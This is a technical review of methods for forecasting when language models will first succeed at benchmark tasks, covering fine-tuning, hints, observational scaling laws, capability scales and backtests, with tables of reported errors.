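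The method also requires many fine-tuning runs. Based on the researchers' list of checkpoints and data sizes, each benchmark took 78 to 189, not counting those used to choose the settings.

### How close the predicted onsets came

Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true onset. Their predictions succeeded on all four benchmarks when the fit included all the small model's checkpoints. They then removed the latest checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. The last column below compares the compute of the first model above the floor with that of the strongest checkpoint the forecast needed.

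| Benchmark | Predicted onset (loss) | True onset (loss) | Advance notice in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

If the predicted loss at which models first succeed is below the true one, models succeeded earlier than expected, because loss falls as models improve. This happened on CoLA, and it is the more dangerous error for anyone arguing that the next model will still fail.

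The tolerance of 0.1 nats is large compared with how far ahead the forecasts were made. Llama 2's loss fell by 0.1 nats between the 13 and 34 billion parameter models, which were trained on the same amount of text, so the tolerance corresponded to a 2.6-fold difference in compute. A forecast for CommonsenseQA or CoLA could therefore count as successful even if its error in compute was about as large as its advance notice.

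Some successful forecasts were also fragile. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. On GSM8K, the earliest successful forecast used fewer checkpoints than one that narrowly failed. The random choice of fine-tuning examples mattered too. The researchers drew two samples at each data size, and on CommonsenseQA one set gave an error of 0.04 nats and the other 1.56.

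The method did better at comparing two sets of training text. A second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on a different mixture of text, and its 3-billion-parameter model also scored at chance on MMLU. Snell and colleagues used only the small models to predict, correctly, that the second series would start to succeed at a higher loss than the first, with loss measured on the same held-out text for both. A developer choosing between datasets may need only this ordering.

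Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% of them. Fine-tuning again moved the onset to weaker models, and they used the fitted law to predict that the prompted onset would occur at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not test this forecast because doing so would require a much larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2.

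#### Which kinds of help move the onset

On MMLU, the onset moved only when training changed the model's parameters. Even the smallest version of LoRA, a method that adds a compact correction to the parameters, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning. Training an artificial prompt while leaving the parameters unchanged did not move the onset, although it raised the scores of models already past it. Giving models five worked examples instead of none did not move the onset either.

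Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up the development of a new one. If it mostly brings out existing abilities, a score of zero with prompting alone is weak evidence of what someone able to fine-tune the model could do with it. The point at which fine-tuned models first succeed, which the researchers measured directly, would then matter more to a regulator than the point at which prompted models first succeed, which they were trying to predict.

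### Hints and the joint law

Hints help a model with each problem separately and leave its parameters alone. Van Adrichem and colleagues define a hint level H, which is zero for the original benchmark and rises as the model gets more help. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a correct solution. At H = 0.3 it sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. At H = 0.3 it leaves 30% of the words visible.
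- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token of the answer. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and this method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test.

The solutions used for truncation and masking leave out the final answer, so a model can't copy it. For logit mixing on the Delphi models, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with the full solution in its prompt.

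As H rose, average scores climbed smoothly, even for models that scored near zero without help. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe all the scores of a model family, at every size and hint level, with one formula:

score = max(F, q + (u − q) · σ(a·x + b·H + c)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or, for families released without a compute ladder, of the number of parameters. F is the floor, q and u are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid, and a, b and c are fitted constants. To predict a larger model's score on the original benchmark, the forecaster enters that model's x and sets H to zero.

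Adding a·x and b·H assumes that x and H are interchangeable. Raising H by one unit has the same effect as raising x by b/a, regardless of the model's size or how much help it already has.

#### Trading a hint for compute

Suppose a forecaster has two models and wants to predict how a third, trained with 10²³ FLOP, will score without hints. The invented scores below follow the formula, with no floor and limits of 0 and 100%.

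| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | Quarter of the solution | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.6% | 44% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.4% | 3.7% | 27% | 78% |

With one attempt at each of 256 problems and no hints, the two models would probably solve at most one or two problems between them. Their scores with hints are easy to measure. Given half the solution, the smaller model scores 7.6% and the larger model, with ten times the compute, scores 27%. In logits, these scores are −2.5 and −1, so ten times the compute adds 1.5. Giving the larger model three quarters of the solution instead of half raises its score from −1 to 1.25, so each quarter adds 2.25. Half a solution therefore adds 4.5, the same as three tenfold increases in compute.

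The forecaster can now start from the larger model's 27% success rate when given half the solution. Removing the hint subtracts 4.5 and using a thousand times as much compute adds 4.5, so the forecast for the 10²³ FLOP model without hints is again 27%.

These numbers roughly resemble the Delphi results on GSM8K. Every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7% when shown half the words of each solution, whereas scores without hints stayed at the floor until about 10²² FLOP.

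The forecast depends on a part of the table that is hard to measure. If removing the last quarter of the hint lowers performance by 3.15 instead of 2.25, the true score at 10²³ FLOP is 13%, half the forecast. The true score is also 13% if a tenfold increase in compute adds only 1.2 without a hint. In both cases, the scores measured with half or more of the solution given could be identical.

### How well hinted forecasts did

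Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study (GSM8K, AIME and part of Humanity's Last Exam), forecasts for the largest model had a median error of 4.3 percentage points with hints and 21 points with a plain sigmoid fitted to unhinted scores. In the main tests, which averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking, hints gave the better forecast for the largest model in 17 of 19 cases.

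The biggest improvement came on AIME, in the Qwen2.5 case mentioned earlier. A plain sigmoid fitted to two small models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored about 12%, an error of 88 points. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3.0 points.

The plain sigmoid is a weak baseline, however. Predicting zero would have missed by about 12 points here, by 23 for the largest Gemma-3 model on AIME, and by 11 for the largest Qwen3 model on Humanity's Last Exam. Hinted forecasts still did much better than that at the median, but their advantage is smaller than it was over the plain sigmoid (4.3 versus 21).

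On Delphi, logit mixing used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the 10²³ FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. The prediction extrapolates a thousandfold in compute to that model, and about a hundredfold to the point where scores without hints begin to rise above the floor. Snell and colleagues extrapolated about fourfold at best, but they were trying to predict where that rise begins on four benchmarks, while this result concerns one model's score on one benchmark.

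The plain sigmoid made errors in both directions on the same ladder. The fit to all the models up to 10²⁰ FLOP was 13 points too low for the largest model, but a fit to only the three smallest was too high. The models in both fits scored close to the floor, so small chance differences between them probably determined the slope. A forecaster could not have corrected for the error without knowing its direction in advance.

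Hinted forecasts also needed several training runs at each scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the scores of three Delphi models, trained from different random seeds, at every compute budget below 10²³ FLOP. They made nine forecasts with logit mixing, each fitted to a different number of budgets. The mean error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used only the original seed at each budget. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives a reason to expect such sensitivity, since the same training recipe can produce models on either side of a jump. Most released model families offer only one model of each size, so outsiders usually can't average across seeds.

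### Whether help can replace scale

The joint law describes measured scores fairly well. With six constants per family, its average error was 3.1 points for masking and 3.3 for truncation. Fitting a separate curve to every model and every hint level reduced these errors to 1.8 and 1.6 points, but required between 42 and 102 constants. For logit mixing, both approaches had an average error of 1.7 points. A single exchange rate between help and scale is therefore a reasonable summary over most of the range.

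Forecasting with hints works least well when models score near the floor, which is where the forecaster needs it most. With masking, the smaller Delphi models all needed about the same amount of help to reach a given low score, so extra compute did little to replace hints. With truncation, no Delphi model below 10²² FLOP scored above 12%, even when its prompt contained the whole solution except the answer. A model may be too weak to use hints at all, in which case showing it more of the solution cannot substitute for training a larger model.

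For extrapolations beyond tenfold on Delphi, masking alone predicted scores that were much too low, and truncation alone predicted scores that were much too high. Averaging the two forecasts worked because their errors partly cancelled, but there is no general reason to expect this on another task.

#### When larger models get more or less from the same help

If the same help improves some sizes of model more than others, a rate measured on small models will not hold for larger ones. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found such a difference in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, when they fine-tuned models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.0% on five mathematics tests after learning from long solutions, and 34.2% after learning from short ones. The 32-billion-parameter model did better with long solutions,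 averaging 73.0% compared with 59.3% for short ones. Snell and colleagues' law takes into account only the number of examples, which would have been a poor measure of the help each model received.

Logit mixing had the opposite problem. With some moderate hints on AIME, smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than larger ones. The smallest model's next-token probabilities were more evenly spread, so mixing in the teacher's logits changed its top choice more often. At H = 1, when the two models' top tokens differed, the teacher's was the top token after mixing 51% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% with the 7-billion-parameter model. Van Adrichem and colleagues mostly removed the reversal by rescaling the teacher's logits to match the spread of the other model's. This reduced the forecast error for the largest Qwen2.5 model from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but they devised the correction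 after seeing the problem and tried it only on AIME.

Longer pretraining can reduce what a model gains from fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model's scores kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. A forecaster using Snell and colleagues' method would enter a lower pretraining loss for the 3-trillion-token checkpoint, even though it scores worse after fine-tuning.

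This probably did not affect the OpenLLaMA results. The decline in OLMo-1B began at roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter, whereas OpenLLaMA's smallest model was trained on about 330. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Developers who train small models on very large amounts of text would have more reason to check for a decline.

#### Different exchange rates at the onset and at full success

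The exchange rate may also depend on whether the forecaster cares about a first success or about mastery. Jones (2021) measured both in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, training about 200 small networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. As compute increased, the best strength achieved on each board size stayed at the level of random play, then rose, then levelled off at perfect play.

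Curves fitted to small boards predicted the curves for large boards well, and the predictions improved as Jones added more board sizes. This is good evidence that we can learn about a hard task from easier versions of it. But each increase in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold, while the compute needed for any improvement over random play rose only fourfold. Jones's fitted constants imply that this second requirement rose even less, by about twofold.

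Over the six steps from the smallest board to the largest, a factor of seven per step compounds to about 118,000, and a factor of four to about 4,100. A forecaster who measured the exchange rate at perfect play and used it to predict the first improvement on the largest board would have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of 29. The joint law for hints has to use a single rate for the whole rise in performance.

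#### Hints that carry no information

Some kinds of help raise scores without making a forecast any better. Van Adrichem and colleagues show this with a hint that simply gives the right answer with probability H and otherwise leaves the model to try alone. If the model's unhinted score is s, its hinted score is

H + (1 − H) · s

Every model that scores 0 without the hint scores H with it. If H = 0.4, a tiny model and one close to succeeding would both score 40%. The paper proves that when a hinted score depends only on H and the unhinted score, the best forecast from all the data is no better than the best forecast from the unhinted scores alone.

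A useful hint has to separate models that all score near zero without it. Truncation often does this. On the seven nearly failing AIME models that loss had ranked poorly, one attempt per problem with truncation was about as accurate as five unhinted attempts. Masking did not improve on unhinted attempts for these models, because it helped some model families more than others. Forecasters can also treat the number of attempts as a hint, using pass@k with H = log₂ k. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this generally gave better forecasts than the plain sigmoid, but worse than truncation and masking combined.

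The smooth curves are also averages over many problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models increasing amounts of a worked chain of reasoning and found that, on 68 to 75% of problems, models sometimes succeeded with a shorter hint but failed with a longer one. Chance may account for some of these reversals, but *Hint Tuning* argues that a few pivotal steps matter more than the length of the hint. A smooth benchmark average may therefore offer little guidance to a regulator worried about one task.

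### Tasks these methods have not covered

Truncation and masking require a correct written solution to every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues used GSM8K's own solutions, but had frontier models write the solutions for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they dropped any question for which they could not obtain a correct solution. If no existing model can do a task, human experts have to write the solutions. A detailed, correct solution to a hazardous task may be too dangerous to write down and give to testers. Fine-tuning similarly requires at least a few hundred examples of the task done properly.

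Neither study tested how often its method predicts a success that does not come. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main results any case in which every model in a family scored zero, on the grounds that this made prediction trivial. It is trivial only for someone who already knows the outcome, which a forecaster who has seen only zeros does not. Snell and colleagues likewise chose four benchmarks on which the larger OpenLLaMA models were known to succeed.

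The hinted forecasts also come from few model series. Of the five families in that study, only Delphi is a true model ladder. The others are released models that had further training after pretraining, so some of the forecast error may come from differences between the models rather than from the method.

Neither study tested hazardous tasks or agentic ones, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one task may help less when an agent has to combine many skills. As a hint, van Adrichem and colleagues propose replaying part of a successful run and letting the model finish. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for software repair.

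Yu and colleagues tested ten base models, which had finished pretraining but not the later training that turns them into agents. On their own, base models score near zero because they can't reliably operate the tools, even if they could write the correct fix. The researchers took successful runs by frontier models and found the first code change in each that made the task's tests pass. They then gave each base model everything that came before this change and measured the probability it assigned to the change. Ranking the models by this probability closely matched the ranking of their finished versions on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, with a rank correlation of 0.964. When the models wrote their own continuations instead, with up to 32 attempts, the correlation was 0.951.

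This shows that replayed runs can reveal differences between agents that all appear to fail. But the study ranks models and does not predict when one will first succeed unaided. It also supplies every step up to the decisive one, so it tests little of the planning and error correction that long tasks require. To predict a first success, testers would have to start models from progressively earlier points and measure how quickly success rates fall. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model. At the lower price, ten attempts from each of ten starting points would cost $300,000 per model.

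## Laws fitted across many model families

Developers usually release only three to five models in a family, which is too few to fit a reliable curve. Hundreds of open models exist, but fitting one curve of ability against training compute to all of them works badly because the same compute produces far more ability in some families than in others. For example, Falcon-7B and Qwen1.5-4B each took about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. Falcon-7B scores 28% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while Qwen1.5-4B scores 57%.

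*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compares models by their scores on ordinary benchmarks. It calls the resulting formulas observational scaling laws because they come from observing existing models rather than training new ones.

### From a table of scores to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Collect a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.
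2. Summarise each model's row in three numbers. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One such sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounts for nearly 80% of the variance. Adding a sum that emphasises mathematics and coding and another that emphasises programming brings the total to about 97%.
3. Check how these numbers relate to compute. Within a family, the general component rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The other two also tend to rise, but less regularly.
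4. Fit a sigmoid from the three numbers to the score on the target task:

   logit(score) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three components, the β weights show how much each matters for the task, and α sets the height of the curve.
5. Convert the result into equivalent compute, the compute a model from a reference family would need to get the same predicted score. Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2 as the reference.

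Other benchmarks can show progress that the target task does not. The Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion parameters both score about 25% on MMLU, but they score 27% and 70% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. The summary numbers therefore differ between the two models.

The forecast itself uses benchmark scores, so it works for models whose training compute is secret, but only once the model exists. A developer can use it to decide whether a finished model needs an expensive test. Predicting what a model will do before training it requires a further step.

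### Predictions for stronger models

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. The default cutoff was the compute of Llama-2-7B, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which put 47 models in the fit and 30 in the test. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers.

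The forecasts followed the rise in scores on all four tasks and were much more accurate than forecasts from training compute. Pooling families helped a good deal. Fitting curves to compute within a single family typically required at least five models. The two families tested this way, Qwen1.5 and OPT, each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another. The pooled method did worse on one additional task, converting text into phonetic symbols, possibly because the eight benchmarks did not cover the necessary skill.

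The researchers also forecast how well models would do as agents on two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. On each, they held out the best tenth of the models, which included GPT-4, and closely predicted the held-out scores from models that scored at least ten points lower. The forecast used GPT-4's own results on up to seven ordinary benchmarks, including a HumanEval score of about 90%. It therefore shows that agent scores were closely related to other benchmark scores, but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted GPT-4's abilities before OpenAI trained it. When the researchers held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

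The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. This was a stronger check because the models did not exist when the researchers made their forecasts. The formulas accurately predicted scores on the four emergent tasks. Forecasts for GSM8K were reasonable, though slightly off with plain prompting.

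This is good evidence that the relation between general benchmarks and these tasks holds for new model families, at least over a few months. It is weaker evidence about first successes, because older models could already do the tasks. Some of the forecasts were also easy. The published curve for subtraction is above 99.9% by 10²⁴ FLOP of equivalent compute, so predicting near-perfect scores was almost enough to forecast the strongest new models correctly.

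### How close the fitted models were to the floor

Ruan and colleagues report that they could often forecast the rise from models that performed only slightly above random. The table shows how far above, giving the success rate that their published formulas predict for a Llama 2 model with exactly the cutoff compute. Other model families can be well above or below this rate.

| Task | Cutoff (FLOP) | Slope per tenfold compute | Success rate at the cutoff | Compute for 50% success |
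|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian questions | 8.4 × 10²² | 2.3 | 2% | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Word unscrambling | 8.4 × 10²² | 2.0 | 9% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.1 × 10²² | 5.5 | 16% | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.1 × 10²² | 2.2 | 18% | 1.0 × 10²³ |

Only the Persian task comes close to a forecast based solely on models that fail. The researchers note that few models in that fit scored above random guessing, which made the uncertainty wider. On the arithmetic tasks, some models in the fit were probably past the steepest part of the curve. For example, the subtraction formula gives a success rate of 82% for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small programming model trained with 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. Either this model could already subtract or the formula is badly wrong for a model it was fitted to.

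The cutoffs also varied with the difficulty of the tasks. For arithmetic, the researchers lowered the cutoff to a quarter because, at the default, so many models were nearly perfect that the forecast would have been trivial. They also dropped GSM8K from the benchmarks used as inputs. For a later test on harder benchmarks, they chose only tasks on which some open models already did reasonably well, and set the cutoff to include more of those models. These choices are sensible for testing the method, but a forecaster whose strongest model still fails can't raise the cutoff to find a success.

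The slopes differ a lot even among these four tasks, so a forecaster can't simply use a typical slope to estimate an upper limit on how well the next model could do.

#### Weights that the scores barely determine

Some of the fitted weights are hard to believe. Ruan and colleagues' formula for predicting success at subtraction relies mainly on a model's score on XWinograd, a multilingual test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. If that score rose by five percentage points and the other scores stayed the same, the model's predicted success would rise from 16% to about 52%. A higher score on Winogrande, a similar test in English, would lower the prediction.

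Such weights may still give good forecasts as long as the benchmarks rise and fall together the way they did among the fitted models, but they could give very poor ones for a model with an unusual mix of abilities. The subtraction formula puts its largest weight on the third component, which varies much less between models than the general component, so the fit estimated this weight from small differences.

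When every model scores zero, the scores do not determine the weights at all. Suppose four models have general and programming abilities of (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), and each fails 100 attempts at a new task. Here are two possible formulas for the success rate:

| Formula | Chance of four zero scores | Forecast for a model at (4, 2) | Forecast for a model at (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit = 4 × general − 14 | 60% | 88% | 0.2% |
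| logit = 4 × programming − 14 | 60% | 0.2% | 88% |

The failures are exactly as likely under both formulas, but the formulas give opposite forecasts. This is worse than the problem with a curve in compute alone, because the forecaster now doesn't know how steep the rise is or which kind of ability causes it.

Only successes on the new task, or knowledge from outside the scores, can show which ability the task needs, so scores on other benchmarks aren't enough, however many there are.

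### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues avoid choosing between abilities, because their common scale gives each model a single capability number:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is the logistic sigmoid, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They estimate the capabilities of 179 models together with the difficulties and slopes, without using training compute or release dates.

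The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

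Using one capability number per model leaves fewer weights to estimate, but a new benchmark still needs a slope and a difficulty. If a model fails all of 100 questions, its success rate is probably below 3%, which means that the benchmark's difficulty exceeds the model's capability by at least 3.5 divided by the slope, with no upper limit. The minimum gap is 1.2 units (about two years of progress at the recent rate) if the slope is 3, and 0.35 units (less than eight months) if the slope is 10.

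Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, and the flat part of the sigmoid, where predicted scores are near zero, helps explain why. Raising a benchmark's estimated difficulty there brings the predicted scores even closer to zero, which improves the fit to models that scored zero, and there are few higher scores to limit the estimate. They add a small penalty on large values to keep the estimates stable, so when nearly every score is zero, the estimated difficulty depends partly on that penalty.

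Overestimating difficulty makes a first success seem likely to come later than it will. This could easily affect tests of hazardous abilities. Most scores on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, were near the bottom of the scale in the data Ho and colleagues used.

The shape of the curve near zero success is uncertain too. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted about as well as the sigmoid, explaining 86.8% of the variance compared with 86.4%, so a forecaster can't use overall fit to choose between them. The choice matters because, with a sigmoid, even a very weak model succeeds occasionally, and enough repeated attempts would eventually reveal its progress. With the cut-off line, the success rate is exactly zero until capability exceeds difficulty, so repeated attempts before then would reveal nothing.

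### Predicting a model that does not exist yet

Benchmark scores can't describe a model that nobody has trained. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, replace them with predictions based on the model's size and the amount of training text. They assume that a few hidden skills determine the scores on all benchmarks, and that each skill follows the formula

skill = a + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N)(log D)

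N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a given skill, all families share the slopes b₁, b₂ and b₃, but each has its own starting level a, which accounts for differences such as data quality. One small model from a new family is enough to estimate a, and the shared slopes then give a forecast for that family's larger models.

Maia Polo and colleagues collected scores on 12 benchmarks for 30 model families. They tested their method by leaving out all but the smallest model of a family and predicting the scores of the rest. It often predicted better than formulas based on total compute. The version they interpret has three skills, which they call reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on parameter count, while knowledge depended strongly on both parameter count and training text.

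The same approach can forecast performance on a separate task. The researchers predicted the skills of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without using its scores, then used other models' results to convert these skills into a HumanEval score, fairly accurately. In another experiment, they used seven models to fit a curve for each problem in a set from MATH, and predicted how the scores of three larger models would grow with repeated attempts. These forecasts were accurate, but the researchers could not have determined the curve for a problem that none of the seven models had solved.

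A single small model can also give a poor estimate of its family's starting level. If it scores at chance on every benchmark that measures reasoning, those scores don't show how weak its reasoning is. Its HellaSwag score may be well above chance, but in this analysis HellaSwag mostly measures knowledge. Predictions for the larger models, made with the shared slopes, would then be based on a badly estimated starting level.

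Maia Polo and colleagues had to drop the separate starting levels for AgentBench, which had fewer results, to avoid overfitting. They also warn that the most flexible version of their method, which learns the curve's shape from the data, may not extrapolate to models very different from those it was fitted to.

### The best scores at a given compute

Zhang and colleagues fit an upper boundary to the scores, which 98% of models with a given pretraining compute should fall below. Their fitting method penalises the boundary 49 times as heavily for being a point below a model's score as for being a point above it, so the boundary ends up near the top of the scores. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they estimate a boundary of 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

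They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%, so the share above it could have been as high as 4%, twice the intended rate. The check covered only levels of compute found in both periods, so it tested whether the boundary stayed in place as training methods changed, not whether it could be extended to larger models.

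In a separate analysis, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the beginning and end of the data, which ran from 2022 to 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Anyone who treated the early boundary as a limit on what models of this size could do would have been badly wrong.

The boundary is less suitable for predicting a first success than for planning an ordinary training run, because it deliberately ignores the top 2% of models. Zhang and colleagues have good reasons to ignore them. One fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best scored 8%. Such a result may come from training on the test questions. But a real first success would also look like an outlier, so a regulator worried about the first dangerous model could not safely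 ignore it.

Scores at the floor do little to locate the boundary. When choosing which models to test, Zhang and colleagues measure how much each score would help determine the curve. A score's contribution to estimating the curve's position is proportional to (σ(1 − σ))², where σ is the curve's height as a fraction of the distance from its lower to its upper limit. The expression equals 0.0625 at the midpoint and about one millionth at a height of 0.1%, so a forecaster would need more than 60,000 models at that height to learn as much about position as from one at the midpoint.

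### Whether new families follow old relations

Pooling families gives a forecaster more models and a wider range of abilities, but the forecast also depends on relations that may not hold in a new family. The relation between compute and general capability, for example, is already known to vary between families. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times as much compute raised capability by 0.46 units among Llama 2 models but only 0.28 among Llama 3.1 models, and they don't know why. *Sloth* assumes that such rates of improvement are the same for every family.

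Training methods also improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, though their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The capability trend they measured also sped up in 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecast made from the trend in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year. Testing the finished model on ordinary benchmarks avoids most of this uncertainty, because the scores already reflect the better training.

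The relation between general capability and performance on the target task seems more stable, judging by the 20 later models that Ruan and colleagues tested. But it doesn't hold equally well for all developers' models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well models identify places from pictures. Several Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

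It is also unclear whether more compute improves the specific abilities that a task may need. Zhang and colleagues applied their boundary to three principal components and found that it clearly rose with pretraining compute only for the general component. It was almost flat for the other two. This conflicts with the weaker upward trends that Ruan and colleagues found within families, although the two studies used different benchmarks and Zhang and colleagues looked at the best models after further training. If a task depends mainly on one of the other components, as the subtraction formula implies, an accurate forecast of general capability could still miss the first success.

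Prediction is hardest when a developer trains a model specifically for the target task. The model's general benchmark scores might hardly change, so a law fitted to earlier families would predict another failure even if the training had made the model succeed.

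## Backtests that hold out stronger models

A backtest tests a forecasting method on results that researchers already have. They hold out the scores of the stronger or newer models, fit the method to the rest, and compare its predictions with the held-out scores. Most accuracy figures for forecasting methods come from backtests.

A backtest of first successes has to meet two stricter conditions. Every model in the fit must score at the floor on the target task. The researchers must also choose the tasks without looking at the hidden models' results, so that the set can include tasks that every hidden model still fails. Without such tasks, the backtest can't measure how often the method predicts a success that doesn't happen.

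### Where to put the cutoff

Ruan and colleagues mostly split models by training compute, fitting on those up to a limit and testing on larger ones. A developer planning a bigger training run needs this kind of prediction, but the split ignores release dates. At the default limit, the models used for fitting include Google's Gemma 2B, from 2024, and the test models include BLOOM, a 2022 model trained with five times as much compute. A forecast made before BLOOM's release could not have used Gemma's scores.

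A cutoff by score makes the floor condition easy to meet, because researchers can keep only the models that score zero. But selecting models by their results distorts the fit. If ten models each have a true success rate of 1% and get 100 attempts, about four will score zero. Fitting only those four underestimates the group's success rate, and the held-out "stronger" models are no stronger than the ones in the fit.

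Splitting models by release date comes closest to what a forecaster would have known, and it tests whether the method still works when training changes. However, newer models are not always stronger. Llama 3.2 1B, released in September 2024, scored 17% on MMLU-Pro, the same as Llama 2 7B, released fourteen months earlier.

The choice of cutoff can change how accurate a method appears, so trying several is worthwhile. Ruan and colleagues varied the share of models they held out from 60% down to 5%, and on the emergent tasks they also tried cutoffs based on score. Forecasts based on general benchmarks had much lower errors than forecasts based on compute or model size in seven of eight comparisons.

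Expanding-window validation gets several tests from data that a single cutoff would use for only one. Researchers sort the models by date and divide them into, for example, four groups. They fit the method to group 1 and test it on group 2, then fit it to groups 1 and 2 and test it on group 3, and finally fit it to groups 1 to 3 and test it on group 4. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted the method to only the most recent period each time, which adapts faster to new training methods but discards older data.

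Adding backtest windows provides less extra evidence about predicting first successes than one might expect, because each task can have only one first success. Once the fit includes a model that succeeds at a task, later forecasts for that task are no longer about a first success. Earlier windows, in which every held-out model fails the task, test only for false alarms.

### Six methods tested on 38 models

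Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used expanding windows to compare six ways of forecasting the best score any model will reach by a given date or with a given amount of compute. Their data covered 38 open models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the hardest MATH problems and MUSR, a test of multistep reasoning.

Two of the methods fit a sigmoid directly from training compute or release date to the benchmark score. The other four fit a straight line from compute or date to a measure of general ability, then a sigmoid from that measure to the score. The measure is either PC-1, the general component from Ruan and colleagues' analysis, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

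The table gives the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses heavily. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.082 is 8.2 percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method was to predict a model's PC-1 from its release date, and then its score from PC-1. The next best used Elo in place of PC-1. Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method to forecast agents' scores for 2026, because almost every leading model has a public Elo rating.

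These errors cover only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten on the benchmark. On these models, the direct forecasts from release date and compute were almost equally accurate. In a separate test on all the held-out models, release date had an error of 0.146 and compute 0.102. Release date predicts the performance of the best available model better than that of models in general, because developers keep releasing small, weak ones.

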